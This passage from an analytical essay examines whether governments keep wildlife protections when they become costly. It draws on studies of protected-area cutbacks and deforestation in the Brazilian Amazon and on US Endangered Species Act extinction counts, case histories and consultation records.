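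Total area also counts every square kilometer equally, so a government could give up a species-rich forest, protect a larger area of desert and report an increase. NUS's *Inadequate compensation for lost or downgraded protected areas threatens global biodiversity*, a summary of research from the National University of Singapore, reports that new protected areas have not made up for the cutbacks of 2011 to 2020. Even if a country has given up only 1% of its parks, that land may have been the only part anyone wanted to use for something else.

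### Which parks governments give up

Keles and her colleagues tested whether valuable parks in the Brazilian Amazon lose protection more often than others. They started from a model in which two government agencies bargain over each park, one seeking economic development and the other seeking to prevent environmental damage.

When the development agency removes a park, it gains the profit that protection prevented, which is the park's opportunity cost. If the model included nothing else, it would predict that the parks with the highest opportunity costs are removed first.

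But the environment agency also cares more about those parks. If protection is removed, its expected loss is the land's environmental value multiplied by the probability that somebody develops it. That probability also rises with the opportunity cost, because people seldom clear land at a loss. The parks developers want most are therefore the ones conservationists most need to keep, so whether they stay protected depends on which agency has more power and can't be predicted from cost alone.

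Illegal clearing reduces what both sides have at stake. If squatters have already cut down half the forest in a park, developers would gain roughly half as much new profit from the park's removal, and conservationists would lose half as much forest. In the researchers' invented example, potential profit is 10 next to a city and falls steadily to 0 at a travel cost of 10. Suppose wardens patrol well near the city and badly far from it, so that the share of forest already lost rises from nothing next to the city to everything at the far end. The stakes for both agencies are then 10 next to the city, 2.5 halfway out (half the profit, on half the forest) and 0 at the far end.

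Suppose the opposite, that loggers overwhelm the parks near the city and leave the remote ones alone. The stakes are 0 next to the city, because the forest there has already gone, 2.5 halfway out, and 0 again at the far end, where nobody could make a profit. An environment agency would then put little effort into defending parks near the city.

The Amazon looks more like the first case. By two of the researchers' three measures, illegal and legal clearing inside parks increased with distance from cities. Conservationists should therefore resist hardest near cities and roads. If governments cut back parks there anyway, supporters of development probably have considerable power.

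#### The Brazilian results

Keles and colleagues compared 51 parks that governments shrank or abolished, or proposed to, between 2006 and 2015 with about 280 that stayed intact. They left out downgrades, because letting local people use a park sometimes reduces conflict and protects the forest better. They measured roads, nearby economic activity, past deforestation and other conditions before or at the very start of that period. They then estimated how each was related to the odds of a cutback among parks that were otherwise alike. Their estimates work out roughly as follows:

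| Difference between two otherwise similar parks | Odds of losing some or all of the area |
|---|---|
| 50 kilometers farther from a road | about 40% lower |
| Twice as large | about 30% higher |
| Twice as much forest already cleared inside | about 17% to 25% higher |
| In the state of Amazonas rather than Rondônia | about 86% to 92% lower |

About 15% of the parks in the sample faced a cutback. For a park with that risk, being 50 kilometers farther from a road would reduce the chance to about 10%.

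The result for roads is fairly good evidence that cost matters, since a road makes it cheaper to get timber and cattle to market. The result also held when the researchers looked separately at strictly protected parks, parks that allow some use, and parks under state or federal control.

The evidence on distance to cities is weaker. Distance made no clear difference in the simplest version of the model. An effect appeared only when the researchers added a term that let it vary with distance, and it disappeared among strictly protected parks and among federal parks. The size of the local economy also made no clear difference once they compared parks within the same state.

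The number of species found nowhere else did not explain the cutbacks either. This offers no evidence that governments make a special effort to protect irreplaceable wildlife, although 51 cases may be too few to reveal a modest effect.

The difference between states is the largest in the table. Amazonas and Rondônia are in the same country and contain much of the same kind of forest, but their politics differ. The researchers describe Rondônia as having a long history of cutbacks. According to PADDDtracker, its governor abolished ten protected areas in 2010 and weakened or shrank four more, which cleared the way for the Jirau hydroelectric dam. The dam is a clear example of opportunity cost, but the model can't separate the effect of such projects from the effect of governors who would have cut protected areas anyway.

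#### Parks that had already failed

Past deforestation raised the risk of a cutback. If developers simply took the best land, untouched forest would be at greater risk, because it has more left to exploit. Keles and her colleagues see this finding as a sign that conservationists also had some influence, and that they gave up damaged parks to keep better ones.

Tesfaw, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *Land-use and land-cover change shape the sustainability and impacts of protected areas*, had found the same pattern in Rondônia. They studied parks that the state abolished for hydropower and rural settlement. The state was most likely to abolish parks where deforestation was about as fast inside as outside, meaning that protection had done little. In some cases the government strengthened protection in other parts that still had their forest. The researchers concluded that parks keep their legal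 status longer when they protect forest effectively.

Rodrigo Medeiros, one of those researchers, told Bertazzo in an interview for Conservation International that Brazilian planners may see a national park as an area that nobody uses and that therefore brings society no benefit.

A government may cut back a damaged park without any bargain with conservationists. Mongabay's *Sharp jump in deforestation when Amazon parks lose protected status* (2014) describes a study by Imazon, a Brazilian research group, of 38 reserves that lost protection between 1998 and 2013. The most common reason was illegal occupation, usually by speculators and ranchers. In such places people took the land and the government later accepted it, much as fishermen broke Mexico's totoaba ban long before the government shrank the gillnet zone. Cost still undermined the protection, but it did so by motivating trespassers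 before it led to changes in the law.

#### Size, people and oil

The earlier finding that large tropical parks and those near population centers are at greater risk comes from *Why do we lose protected areas* (Symes, Rao and colleagues, 2016), which used data from 44 countries over 110 years. Large parks may be at greater risk because they cost more to patrol, which is how Keles and her colleagues interpret the link, but they are also more likely to contain ore or a good site for a dam.

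Mongabay's *Large sized protected areas at greater risk of losing protection* (2015) connected the research to Virunga National Park, home to endangered mountain gorillas. In 2006, the government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo had granted an oil concession that overlapped the park. Exploration stopped in 2014, but a 2015 law allowed it in every protected area in the country, and the government said it intended to shrink Virunga. Here, interest in oil clearly led to weaker rules. A single case can show that this happens, but we know about this one because the government acted. Parks where prospectors found oil and the government refused to let them drill are just as relevant, and they don't appear in a database of cutbacks.

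A more basic limitation of these studies is that they mostly compare expensive parks with cheap ones. Keles and her colleagues fixed each park's conditions at their levels around 2000 to 2006, so their results don't show what happens to the same park when its value rises. A park near a road might be at risk because the land is valuable, because trespassers can reach it easily, or because nearby voters resent it. Only some of these explanations imply that a jump in beef prices would put the park in more danger.

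### What happens to the forest afterwards

Deforestation after a protected area is cut back helps to show what the government gave up. If clearing speeds up after a park is abolished, the law was holding back somebody who stood to profit, and removing it caused a real loss. If nothing changes on the ground, either nobody wanted the land or protection had already failed.

Keles, Pfaff and Mascia (2023), in *Does the Selective Erasure of Protected Areas Raise Deforestation*, use a simple calculation to explain why removing a park causes deforestation only where people want to clear the land and enforcement has been stopping them. Someone clears land in a park illegally if the profit exceeds the expected fine, which is the fine times the chance of getting caught. Suppose clearing a plot would earn $100 and the fine is $500. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is $50, so the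 person clears the plot whether or not it is in a park. With a 30% chance, the expected fine is $150, so the person doesn't clear the plot unless the government abolishes the park. In a remote place where clearing would lose money, the park makes no difference.

Simple comparisons suggest that removing protection does a good deal of damage. Imazon found that deforestation in ten of its areas rose by an average of 50% within five years of the loss of protection. *Tropical deforestation and carbon emissions from protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement* (Forrest, Mascia and colleagues, 2015) found that in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Malaysia and Peru, forests where protection had been cut back lost trees far faster than protected forests, and slightly faster than forests that had never been protected.

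Neither comparison can separate the effect of removing protection from the effect of whatever led governments to remove it. If governments abolish parks that ranchers are already invading, those parks will lose more forest than the others even if the legal change has no effect. Deforestation might also have risen anyway in the ten places covered by the Imazon figure.

#### Three states, two kinds of result

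Keles, Pfaff and Mascia tried to deal with this by finding better comparisons. They took a random sample of points across the Brazilian Amazon and used satellite data to see which lost tree cover between 2001 and 2015. They matched points in parks that governments shrank or abolished between 2009 and 2012 with points in intact parks that had similar terrain, road access and past deforestation, then compared how clearing changed in the two groups.

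The cutbacks had no detectable effect in Roraima, where few people were clearing forest anywhere, or in Pará, where the parks that governments cut back had been doing worse than the rest.

Between 2001 and 2008, the parks that Rondônia would later cut back lost 22.1% of their tree cover, while those that stayed intact lost 0.6%. Many of the parks that were later cut back were losing forest as fast as unprotected land, and they continued to do so after the cutback. The researchers had no good comparison for these parks because they could find no intact ones that had lost forest so quickly.

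But some of the land that lost protection had been in good condition. The researchers found that removing protection there raised the chance of a point losing its trees by about 0.8 percentage points a year. (Their text gives the figure as 0.008%, but they recorded each point as either cleared or not, so their coefficient of 0.008 means 0.8 percentage points.) That is a large increase compared with the 0.6% that intact parks in the state had lost over eight years.

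The result fits their theory well, though one of their own checks casts some doubt on it. A joint test found differences between the two groups in Rondônia before the cutbacks, while another test did not. Their overall conclusion also changed with the method. In an earlier conference summary, Keles, Pfaff and Mascia (2020) reported that the Amazon cutbacks raised forest loss because most of the affected forest faced pressure. In the published version, they report an increase only where protection had been working.

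#### Why a newer method finds more damage

Moretz-Sohn and Costa (2026) reached a stronger conclusion in a preprint about cutbacks from 2009 to 2015, *Protected Area Erasure Accelerates Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*. They found no effect on deforestation using difference-in-differences, a standard method, but using a newer version, synthetic difference-in-differences, they found that cutbacks raised deforestation by about 23% from its earlier level.

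The standard method subtracts the change in places that kept protection from the change in places that lost it. Suppose the parks a government cut back lost 10 square kilometers of forest a year both before and after the decision, while intact parks lost 2 a year throughout. Neither rate changed, so the method gives an effect of zero.

This is correct only if clearing in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the cutback. That may not hold, because governments don't choose parks at random. Suppose the police had been cracking down in the worst places, so that clearing in the first group would have fallen from 10 to 8 if the parks had stayed protected. Then the cutback caused 2 square kilometers of clearing a year that the standard method would not detect. Something like this is plausible in Brazil, where deforestation in the Amazon fell by more than 70% between 2004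 and 2012 and the government gave priority to the districts with the most clearing.

The synthetic method gives more weight to intact parks whose earlier deforestation rose and fell in step with that of the parks that lost protection, and to the earlier years that make the best baseline. If clearing fell from 5 square kilometers a year to 3 in this weighted group but stayed at 10 in the parks that lost protection, the method would correctly estimate that losing protection added 2 square kilometers of clearing a year.

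Moretz-Sohn and Costa argue that earlier studies found no effect because of this flaw in the standard method. Their argument is good against simple comparisons between parks that governments cut back and parks they kept. It is weaker against Keles, Pfaff and Mascia, who also looked for intact parks with a similar history and did find an effect in one setting. The two results are compatible if the average 23% increase comes mainly from places where protection had been working.

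When a government abolishes a park to build a dam, the dam brings roads and workers at the same time. Past deforestation can't predict this, so even the synthetic method may attribute damage from the dam to the legal change. Moretz-Sohn and Costa also report that pasture expansion rose by 40% and the growth of mining areas by 3,471%. The mining figure is probably so large because there was hardly any mining to begin with.

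Removing protection seems to cause damage in some places but little in those that were already unprotected in practice. The cutbacks that matter most are therefore a minority, of uncertain size, in which a park had prevented a profitable activity and the government then allowed it.

### How to test whether rising cost is the cause

The best test of whether cost explains cutbacks would follow the same parks for decades while their value changed for reasons outside the government's control. Land prices are a poor guide because weaker protection can raise them. Keles and her colleagues note that the price of forest land in Brazil doubled between 2010 and 2012, around the time a new forest law made development easier. A researcher who saw prices and cutbacks rise together in those years might wrongly conclude that higher prices caused the cutbacks.

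The world price of gold would be a more useful measure of cost, since park agencies can do little to change it. Researchers could compare parks that lie over known gold deposits with similar parks that don't. If cost drives cutbacks, they should increase after a jump in the gold price in the parks with deposits but not in the others. If cutbacks depend mainly on who is in power, they should increase in both groups after an election, whatever the price of gold. It is also possible, and perhaps most likely, that high prices lead to cutbacks only under governments that already care little about parks.

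Such a study should count decisions as well as parks, so that one law covering fifty parks isn't treated as fifty independent pieces of evidence. It should also include proposals that failed. Golden Kroner and colleagues found at least 737 proposed cutbacks in the United States between 1944 and 2017, most of them since 2000 and nearly all of those for industrial-scale development. The government enacted only 34 industrial cutbacks. Many proposals overlap or repeat one another, so these figures don't give a success rate, but they show that a good deal of commercial pressure on American parks has not led to cutbacks.

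Finally, researchers would need to estimate how much money was at stake each time. None of the studies above does this. They use distance to a road or the type of project as a proxy for value, which shows that some parks are at greater risk than others but not how much money it takes for a government to cut protections. Without that figure, we can't tell whether a government failed to make even the tiny sacrifice that Christiano's argument requires.

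## How many species have died out under US protection

Extinctions are a more direct measure of whether wildlife survives than changes to park boundaries, because a park can lose its legal protection and still keep its forest. The United States is a good place to count extinctions because the government keeps a list of the species it has promised to protect, with the date each was added.

Few species have died out after being added to the US endangered species list. The fullest count is 26 confirmed or possible extinctions among nearly 1,700 species that were probably still alive when protection began. It is much harder to work out how many of the others survived because of the law.

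### The count of lost species

The count comes from Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues (2019), in *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act*. They checked 1,747 species, subspecies and distinct populations that were or had once been listed under the Act. All four authors work for the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the groups that sued over the vaquita. The Center also sues to get species listed, so it has an interest in showing that the Act works.

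The study counted a species as lost if nobody had seen it for at least ten years, people had searched its habitat adequately, and a known threat could explain its absence. It classed a lost species as extinct if the searches made survival very unlikely, and otherwise as possibly extinct. By these criteria, 97 species were lost, 23 extinct and 74 possibly extinct.

Of the 97 species, 71 were last seen before they were listed, on average 24 years before. Greenwald and colleagues leave these out when they judge the Act, because it could not have saved species that were already gone. Of the 26 that were still around after listing, four are confirmed extinct and 22 are possibly extinct.

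One of the paper's reviewers questioned the exclusion of the 71, arguing in PeerJ's published *Review History* that a last sighting one or two years before listing means little unless somebody was looking hard at the time. According to the final paper, people surveyed for all 71 both before and after listing. That is less convincing for a species seen the year before listing than for one that had been missing for decades.

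#### What "more than 99% saved" leaves out

The paper also concludes that the Act has saved more than 99% of the species under its protection. Excluding the 71 leaves 1,676 species that it could have saved. Of these, 99.8% survived if only the four confirmed extinctions are counted, or 98.4% if the 22 possible extinctions are included. The paper's figure is therefore correct only if at least ten of those 22 species are still alive, although nobody has seen any of them for a decade or more.

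"Saved" is also too strong, since some of these species would have survived without the law. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2023) still repeated the 99% figure when it announced that it was removing 21 extinct species from the list.

#### The count since 2019

Those 21 removals nearly tripled the official number of extinctions. The government had removed 11 species as extinct by 2019, so the total rose to 32. *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not* (Bittel, 2026), an article for the Natural Resources Defense Council, still gives that total in November 2026.

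Most of the 21 species were probably among the 97 already, since the most recent confirmed sighting of any of them was in 2004. Seven had a confirmed sighting after listing, including Bachman's warbler and the San Marcos gambusia, a small Texas fish. Two of these seven, both Maui birds, survived for 26 and 29 years after listing. The maximum among Greenwald and colleagues' 26 species was 23 years, so they may have missed a couple of losses or dated the sightings differently.

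The official total will probably keep lagging behind the real one. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had planned to remove 23 species from the list, but it kept a Hawaiian plant after surveys found new places where the plant might grow. It also put off a decision on the ivory-billed woodpecker because experts disagreed substantially about the evidence, according to its *Removal of 21 Species From the List of Endangered and Threatened Wildlife* (2023). Greenwald and colleagues favor keeping possibly extinct species on the list, since it costs little and some may turn up again.

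### What the estimate of 291 assumes

Greenwald and colleagues estimate that the Act has prevented about 291 extinctions. They multiply the number of surviving listed species by the chance that such a species would die out within a century without protection, and by the share of a century for which the Act has protected it.

The chance they use is 67%. It comes from earlier research on species that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps a worldwide list of threatened species, classes as endangered. The average species had been on the US list for 25 years, or a quarter of a century. With 97 of the 1,747 species gone, 1,650 remain:

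1,650 × 0.67 × 0.25 ≈ 276

The published figure of 291 is what the formula gives if only the 11 species that the government had removed as extinct are subtracted from the 1,747. The difference is small. The choice of 67% matters much more:

| Assumed risk of extinction per century without the Act | Extinctions prevented |
|---|---|
| 67% | 276 |
| 40% | 165 |
| 20% | 83 |
| 10% | 41 |

The same reviewer doubted that 67% was the right figure for the US list. The IUCN uses numerical thresholds for population size and rate of decline, whereas the Act's definitions of "endangered" and "threatened" are vague. The formula also counts "threatened" species the same as "endangered" ones, though their situation is less urgent. Greenwald and colleagues reply that US species tend to have very small populations by the time they are listed, and that the two lists overlap a good deal.

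Other choices in the formula lower the estimate. Earlier studies treated every species as protected since 1973, which would raise the estimate here to nearly 500. The formula also spreads the 67% risk evenly over a century, which gives a risk of about 17% over 25 years. If a species instead faced the same risk in each year it survived, its risk over the first 25 years would be about 24%, and the total would be about 400.

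None of these figures measures the Act's effect. If all 1,650 surviving species would have lived without any law, the formula would still give 276 rescues, because the 67% is an assumption about what would have happened without the Act, which nobody has observed. Even on this assumption, about 83% of the species would have survived 25 years unprotected, and the Act would have raised that to 98%. That is a big improvement but far less than saving 99% of them.

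Showing that the Act did some good is easier than measuring how much. Losing 26 of 1,676 species in 25 years is equivalent to an extinction risk of about 6% per century. If the Act made no difference, listed species would have faced a risk that low without it, which is hard to believe because they were often down to a few dozen individuals.

*Biocultural aspects of species extinctions*, a review article, describes another approach, in which Bolam and colleagues asked specialists what would have happened to particular birds and mammals without conservation. They estimated that extinction rates would have been 2.9 to 4.2 times higher. If the same ratio applied to the 26 US losses, protection would have prevented roughly 50 to 80 more. This is only a rough check, since the ratio covers conservation of every kind. According to the review, the ratio is also almost certainly too low, because Bolam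 and colleagues counted only clear cases.

### Comparing listed species with similar unlisted ones

Some researchers have tried to approximate a world without the Act by following species that were in trouble but never listed. Ferraro, McIntosh and Ospina compared 135 listed vertebrates with 295 unlisted ones in *The Effectiveness of Listing under the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (2006), a working paper that became a journal article in 2007.

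They used scores from NatureServe, an organization that rates how endangered each species is, from 0 (extinct) to 5 (secure). For each listed species, they picked the four unlisted species most like it in body size, type of animal, starting score, scientific attention and the politics of its home states. Then they compared how the scores changed between 1993 and 2004. If a listed minnow fell from 2 to 1.5 while four similar unlisted fish fell to 1 on average, the estimated benefit of listing would be half a point, even though the minnow had declined.

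On average, listing made no detectable difference. But the results split sharply once the researchers separated the quarter of species that received the most government money, about 95% of the total, from the rest:

| Listed species | Effect on score | Chance of becoming more endangered | Chance of becoming less endangered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-funded quarter (34 species) | up 0.41 to 0.52 | 9.6 points lower | 8.4 points higher |
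| All others (101 species) | down 0.16 to 0.22 | 11.5 points higher | 7.4 points lower |

Ferraro and colleagues think the most likely reason that listing a species without funding would do harm is that landowners get rid of a listed animal, or its habitat, before the law can restrict what they do with their land. Funding may prevent this by paying for enough monitoring to make owners fear getting caught.

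The harm to poorly funded species could disappear if some unmeasured factor had doubled their odds of being listed and also made them decline. The benefit of funding could withstand a much stronger hidden factor, but that benefit became small and unreliable when the researchers instead used recent population trends, which were missing for many species.

The comparison group may also make the Act look less effective than it is. The researchers left out species listed after 1993. Species that were declining fast were more likely to be listed in those years, so this probably removed some of the worst cases from the comparison group. The study also covers only full species of vertebrates, while 57 of the 97 lost species were mollusks or plants.

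*The Effectiveness of the Endangered Species Act* (Taylor, Suckling and Rachlinski, 2005), an earlier and more favorable study, examined trends for 1,095 listed species and found that those with critical habitat for at least two years were more than twice as likely to be improving. However, it did not compare listed species with unlisted ones. Ferraro and colleagues also object that the kinds of species the government listed changed over time. Some of the early listings were birds of prey, which could have recovered after the ban on the pesticide DDT whether or not they were listed.

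The Act has probably prevented between several dozen and a few hundred extinctions. The matched comparison gives reason to doubt the higher figures, and it suggests that an unfunded listing does much less than the law's wording implies.

### How many losses were due to cost

Most of the 26 species that disappeared after listing were almost gone by the time they were listed. Greenwald and colleagues found population estimates for 19 of them. Thirteen had fewer than 100 individuals left, and eight of those had fewer than ten. Two Hawaiian birds had official estimates in the hundreds, but these were guesses based on sightings of single birds. Many of these species could have died out even if the government had been willing to spend almost any amount to save them.

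Greenwald and colleagues call the remaining four "true conservation failures" because at least 100 of each were alive when protection began and nobody did enough to save them. They are the Morro Bay kangaroo rat, a Hawaiian plant called the pamakani, a freshwater mussel and the dusky seaside sparrow.

#### The dusky seaside sparrow

The dusky seaside sparrow was a small, dark bird that lived only in salt marshes around Titusville, Florida. Some nested on Merritt Island, and others a few miles inland along the St. Johns River. The Federal Register notice of its extinction (1990) cites an estimate that Merritt Island once had 2,000 pairs.

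The marshes also bred billions of mosquitoes. Local authorities sprayed them with DDT in the 1940s and 1950s, and one naturalist estimated that the sparrow population fell by 70%. From 1956 they built dikes and flooded the marshes, which stopped the mosquitoes from breeding but also killed the grasses the sparrows nested in. NASA then bought much of the island for the Kennedy Space Center. The Fish and Wildlife Service ran the spare land as a wildlife refuge, but the flooding continued. Parker Bauer, who joined the last searches for the bird, writes in The American Scholar's *Of a Fire on the Marsh* that this was largely for the comfort of space workers and their families. By 1973 surveyors found only two singing males on the island, and after 1977 they found none.

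The government listed the dusky seaside sparrow in 1967, under a forerunner of the Endangered Species Act of 1973. The bird still had a good chance of surviving, unlike most of the listed species that later died out. A 1968 survey estimated that there were 894 singing males in the St. Johns marshes, and the government spent $2.6 million on a second refuge there, which opened in 1971.

But ranchers were draining and burning the marsh, and the state wanted an expressway through it to link the space center with Walt Disney World. Herbert Kale, an ornithologist, asked for a route that avoided the birds but won only a two-year delay. The number of singing males fell from 110 in 1972 to 37 in 1974.

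The new refuge had no staff of its own. Its managers left a drainage ditch open for ten years, and they waited four years before asking for a machine to cut firebreaks. In 1975 the Fish and Wildlife Service moved its only expert on the dusky to Washington, where an official said there was "a higher priority need". That December, before the machine had arrived, a rancher's fire spread to the refuge and burned 2,100 acres. Surveyors counted 11 males the following spring.

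A two-month search in 1980 found four male dusky seaside sparrows and no females. Biologists wanted to breed the males with females of a related subspecies, then breed each generation of daughters with dusky males. The first generation would have been 50% dusky, the second 75%, and the sixth 98.4%. The Fish and Wildlife Service refused at first because it held that the Endangered Species Act did not protect hybrids. In 1982 it allowed a private project that used no federal money and released no birds on the refuges. By then the males were old, and the last one died in June 1987.

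Mosquito control, ranching and the expressway destroyed most of the habitat, and officials did not stop them to save the sparrow. But the final losses came from a failure to take fairly cheap measures. The $2.6 million for the refuge was about two millionths of what the US economy produced in 1971, more than the millionth that Christiano thinks humanity would easily spend on all weaker creatures. Firebreaks and a biologist would presumably have cost much less. The country was willing to pay for the land, but the agency in charge then turned to other work.

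The Act protects subspecies as well as species, but some people may think the loss of the dusky was minor. Ornithologists had reclassified it as a subspecies in 1973, and later research found its mitochondrial DNA nearly identical to that of other seaside sparrows on the Atlantic coast. Fewer birdwatchers came to look for the dusky after the reclassification, and Kale called it a "bird without a constituency".

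#### Disease and invasive species in Hawaii

Hawaii and other Pacific islands account for 64 of the 97 lost species. In Hawaii, species have often died out for reasons other than demand for their land. Many of the islands' birds had no resistance to avian malaria, which spread through mosquitoes that people had accidentally introduced. Rats, snails and other invasive animals killed off many more native species.

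The po'ouli, a Hawaiian honeycreeper, lived in a nature reserve on Maui. Researchers confirmed five or six birds there in the mid-1990s and only three in 1997, and the last sighting was in 2004. Protecting the bird did not require stopping a dam or moving an expressway, so opportunity cost explains very little about a loss like this one.

Money could still have helped some Hawaiian species. A state program for plants with fewer than 50 individuals left has brought 177 species into cultivation and built fences to keep out animals that eat the plants. In 2019 it faced a budget cut of about 70%. If some of those plants die out, the cost of active rescue will be part of the reason.

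Freshwater mussels in the Southeast are harder to classify. They made up eight of the 21 species removed in 2023, and people had heavily altered their rivers, partly by building dams. All eight were last seen before they were listed, so none counts as a failure of the Act. But the rivers' value for other purposes may well have doomed them before the law applied. Judging the Act only by what happens after listing leaves such cases out.

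### Species that died out while waiting

At least 47 species have died out while the government was considering whether to protect them. A 2004 study found 42, and the Fish and Wildlife Service later turned down five more because they were already extinct, including the Tacoma pocket gopher and a snail called the beaverpond marstonia. That is nearly twice the 26 that died out after being listed.

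The Act's high survival rate therefore applies only to species that were listed in time. The law allows about two years for a listing decision, but Greenwald and colleagues report an average of 12. *Too few, too late*, a study of the Act's first 48 years, reports that species tend to be listed only once their populations are very low, which makes recovery slower and extinction more likely.

Listing has since almost stopped. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Alleged Trump Policy Against Protecting Wildlife Under Endangered Species Act* (2026) counts three new listings in nearly two years, all under court order, compared with a long-run average of 34 a year. *How many species in the United States warrant consideration for Endangered Species* (Greenwald, Kemppinen and colleagues, 2026) identifies 2,204 unlisted species that face documented threats and may need protection.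 Even at 34 a year, listing them all would take about 65 years.

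## Whether the protections that held were expensive

Most protected land has kept its legal status, and nearly all the species that were alive when the US government listed them still exist. But we can't infer how much governments will give up for wildlife without knowing how much these protections cost. If a park like Heron Valley stayed protected before copper made it expensive to protect, that is only weak evidence that the government would keep protecting it at a high cost.

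Nobody records what each protection has cost, so researchers have to work from indirect evidence, such as the location of parks, what happened to building projects, land prices and congressional funding.

### Parks on steep and remote land

Governments tend to put parks on land with little demand for other uses. Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, divided 147 countries into one-kilometer squares and estimated how terrain and location affected the chance that a square was in a park. In most countries the protected squares were higher, steeper and farther from roads and cities. Parks tended to lie away from roads in 108 countries and near them in 26. Parks with the strictest rules were on steeper and more remote land than those with looser rules, so the strictest protections were often among the least expensive to keep.

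Joppa and Pfaff, however, found no clear worldwide tendency for protected areas to avoid good farmland, and they note that US national wildlife refuges tend to be on low-lying, productive land. *Opportunities drive the global distribution of protected areas*, a more recent study, describes a common practice of putting parks on land with low opportunity costs, "at least at the time of their establishment". A new road or an oil discovery can raise those costs later, as it did at Virunga.

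#### Comparing parks with similar land

Putting parks on unwanted land also makes them look more effective than they are. Suppose 95% of the forest in a mountain park survives, against 60% in the rest of the country. The park seems to have saved 35% of its forest. But if 90% of the forest survived on unprotected mountains with similar slopes and roads, the park saved only about 5%. The other 90% would have survived anyway, and protecting it cost people almost nothing.

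Joppa and Pfaff (2010), in *Global protected area impacts*, made this kind of comparison, called matching, for nearly 150 countries. In about 80% of them, matching cut the apparent benefit of protection by half or more.

The best reply to anyone who thinks that parks protect only worthless land comes from Cristiano, Pillay and colleagues (2025), in *Role of protected areas in mitigating range loss and local extinctions*. They compared maps of where 483 mammal species lived around 1970 and around 2015, using squares of about 100 square kilometers. They matched squares by natural habitat, land use, elevation, slope, population density and travel time to the nearest city. Then they counted the share of species that had vanished from each square:

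| Status of the land | Mammal species lost from the average square |
|---|---|
| Protected since the 1970s | 10.3% |
| Protected later | 15.8% |
| Unprotected, within about 10 kilometers of a park | 16.8% |
| Never protected | 20.7% |

Long protection apparently halved the losses, and steep slopes can't explain this because the researchers compared steep land with steep land. But the same figures suggest that about 79% of the species in an average square would have survived there without a park. Roughly another 10% survived because of the park, and 10% disappeared despite it.

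Even this may overstate how willing governments are to keep expensive protections. Cristiano and colleagues included only parks that still existed, so any that governments abolished when they became expensive are missing from the protected group. They also did not match squares by the value of their ore or timber. Some of what the parks prevented was probably hunting, and stopping a poacher costs a country much less than turning down a mine.

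The benefit also looks smaller when each species counts equally. On average, a species lost 26% of the range that had been protected since the 1970s and 32% of the range that had never been protected. That comparison does not match protected land with similar unprotected land, and a few species with tiny protected ranges could affect it a lot.

### Federal projects that went ahead

Consultations under the Endangered Species Act should be a more direct test, because in each one officials assess whether a particular project would harm a particular species. In *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision*, Malcom and Li (2015), who both worked for the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife, examined all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded between January 2008 and April 2015. More than 92% ended informally, and the other 6,829 went to formal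 review. Officials found in two cases that a project would jeopardize a species, and they stopped no projects.

In *Testimony of Ya-Wei Li*, Li (2017) described the two cases to a congressional subcommittee. In one, the Forest Service revised its plan for using fire retardant on national forests. In the other, a California water project that threatened the delta smelt, a small fish, could also go ahead if its operators took steps to reduce the harm.

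Li also told the subcommittee about an older count, and Li and Malcom later helped to analyze the records of the National Marine Fisheries Service for Evans, Malcom and Li (2019), in *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection*:

| Agency and period | Formal consultations | Jeopardy findings | Projects stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and Wildlife Service, 1987–1991 | about 2,000 | 350 | 18 |
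| Fish and Wildlife Service, 2008–2015 | 6,829 | 2 | 0 |
| National Marine Fisheries Service, 2000–2017 | 4,934 | 72 | 0 |

Two large consultations produced 63% of the 350 early jeopardy findings. Even without them, about 6.5% of formal consultations in that period ended in a jeopardy finding, compared with 0.03% two decades later.

#### Solved early or never found

Defenders of Wildlife (2025) attributes the drop to better planning. The group argues that agencies have learned what harms a species and change projects before anyone needs to declare jeopardy. Its example is the Virginia northern flying squirrel, which logging had nearly wiped out. A survey around 1985 found only 11 squirrels. Wildlife officials began to review every project in suitable habitat in the Monongahela National Forest, which contained over 90% of the squirrel's known habitat, and logging plans changed as a result.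 The squirrel came off the endangered list in 2013.

Li told the subcommittee that he found it "difficult to believe" that early planning explained every case. Some of the projects were highly controversial, and their sponsors cared mainly about getting them done. He worried that the Fish and Wildlife Service, short of money and under political pressure, was approving projects it should have changed further. He raised these doubts even though he was there to argue that the law worked well and needed no amendment.

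The marine records give some support to his worry. The National Marine Fisheries Service found jeopardy in 1.5% of its formal consultations, about fifty times the rate at the Fish and Wildlife Service, although both apply the same law. Its rate also stayed flat for 17 years, when one would expect some decline if agencies had been learning to avoid conflicts. In 22 consultations, the agency proposing the action thought it would do no serious harm, but the marine experts concluded that it would jeopardize a species.

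But the two agencies review different kinds of projects. Many of the marine findings involved pesticides or fishery plans, which affect several species over huge areas, and redesigning a national pesticide approval may be harder than moving a bridge. The gap is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the Fish and Wildlife Service ignored harm to species.

Under either explanation, these consultations are weak evidence of how governments behave when protection is expensive. If early planning resolved the conflicts cheaply, the government's commitment was barely tested. If officials avoided finding jeopardy, the commitment gave way under pressure and no record shows it.

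The rules also limit how much these protections can cost developers. Any alternative that the wildlife agency proposes after a jeopardy finding must be "economically and technically feasible" for the developer. Altering a project therefore costs its sponsor something, but usually no more than the sponsor can afford. Costs go beyond that only when no such alternative exists, and very few of those cases have reached the exemption committee.

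#### Costs that the counts leave out

Lawyers who represent developers and public agencies object that the number of jeopardy findings doesn't measure cost. In Nossaman's *Widely Divergent Views of Section 7 Consultation Described in PNAS Articles*, a law firm's reply to Malcom and Li, Paul Weiland points out that the Fish and Wildlife Service doesn't try to collect data on what developers spend to comply. The median formal consultation took 62 days, but Weiland notes that the Service decides when to start counting. A short consultation can also lead to expensive changes to a project.

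The alternatives that let a project continue can be costly for somebody. High Country News gives the example of farmers who sometimes receive less irrigation water to protect the delta smelt. A database that records only "jeopardy, project continued" doesn't distinguish a season of lost crops from a cheap change of schedule.

Newer figures mainly concern the workload. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Review of the ESA Interagency Section 7 Consultation Process* (2023) reports an average of about 1,000 formal and 11,000 informal consultations a year. Between 2003 and 2022, the staff handling them fell by 20%, while the number of listed species rose by 39%. The Service estimated that it needed $171 million a year to complete the reviews on time, about $50 million more than it had. With fewer staff handling more files, a low number of jeopardy findings is even harder to interpret.

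### What landowners gave up

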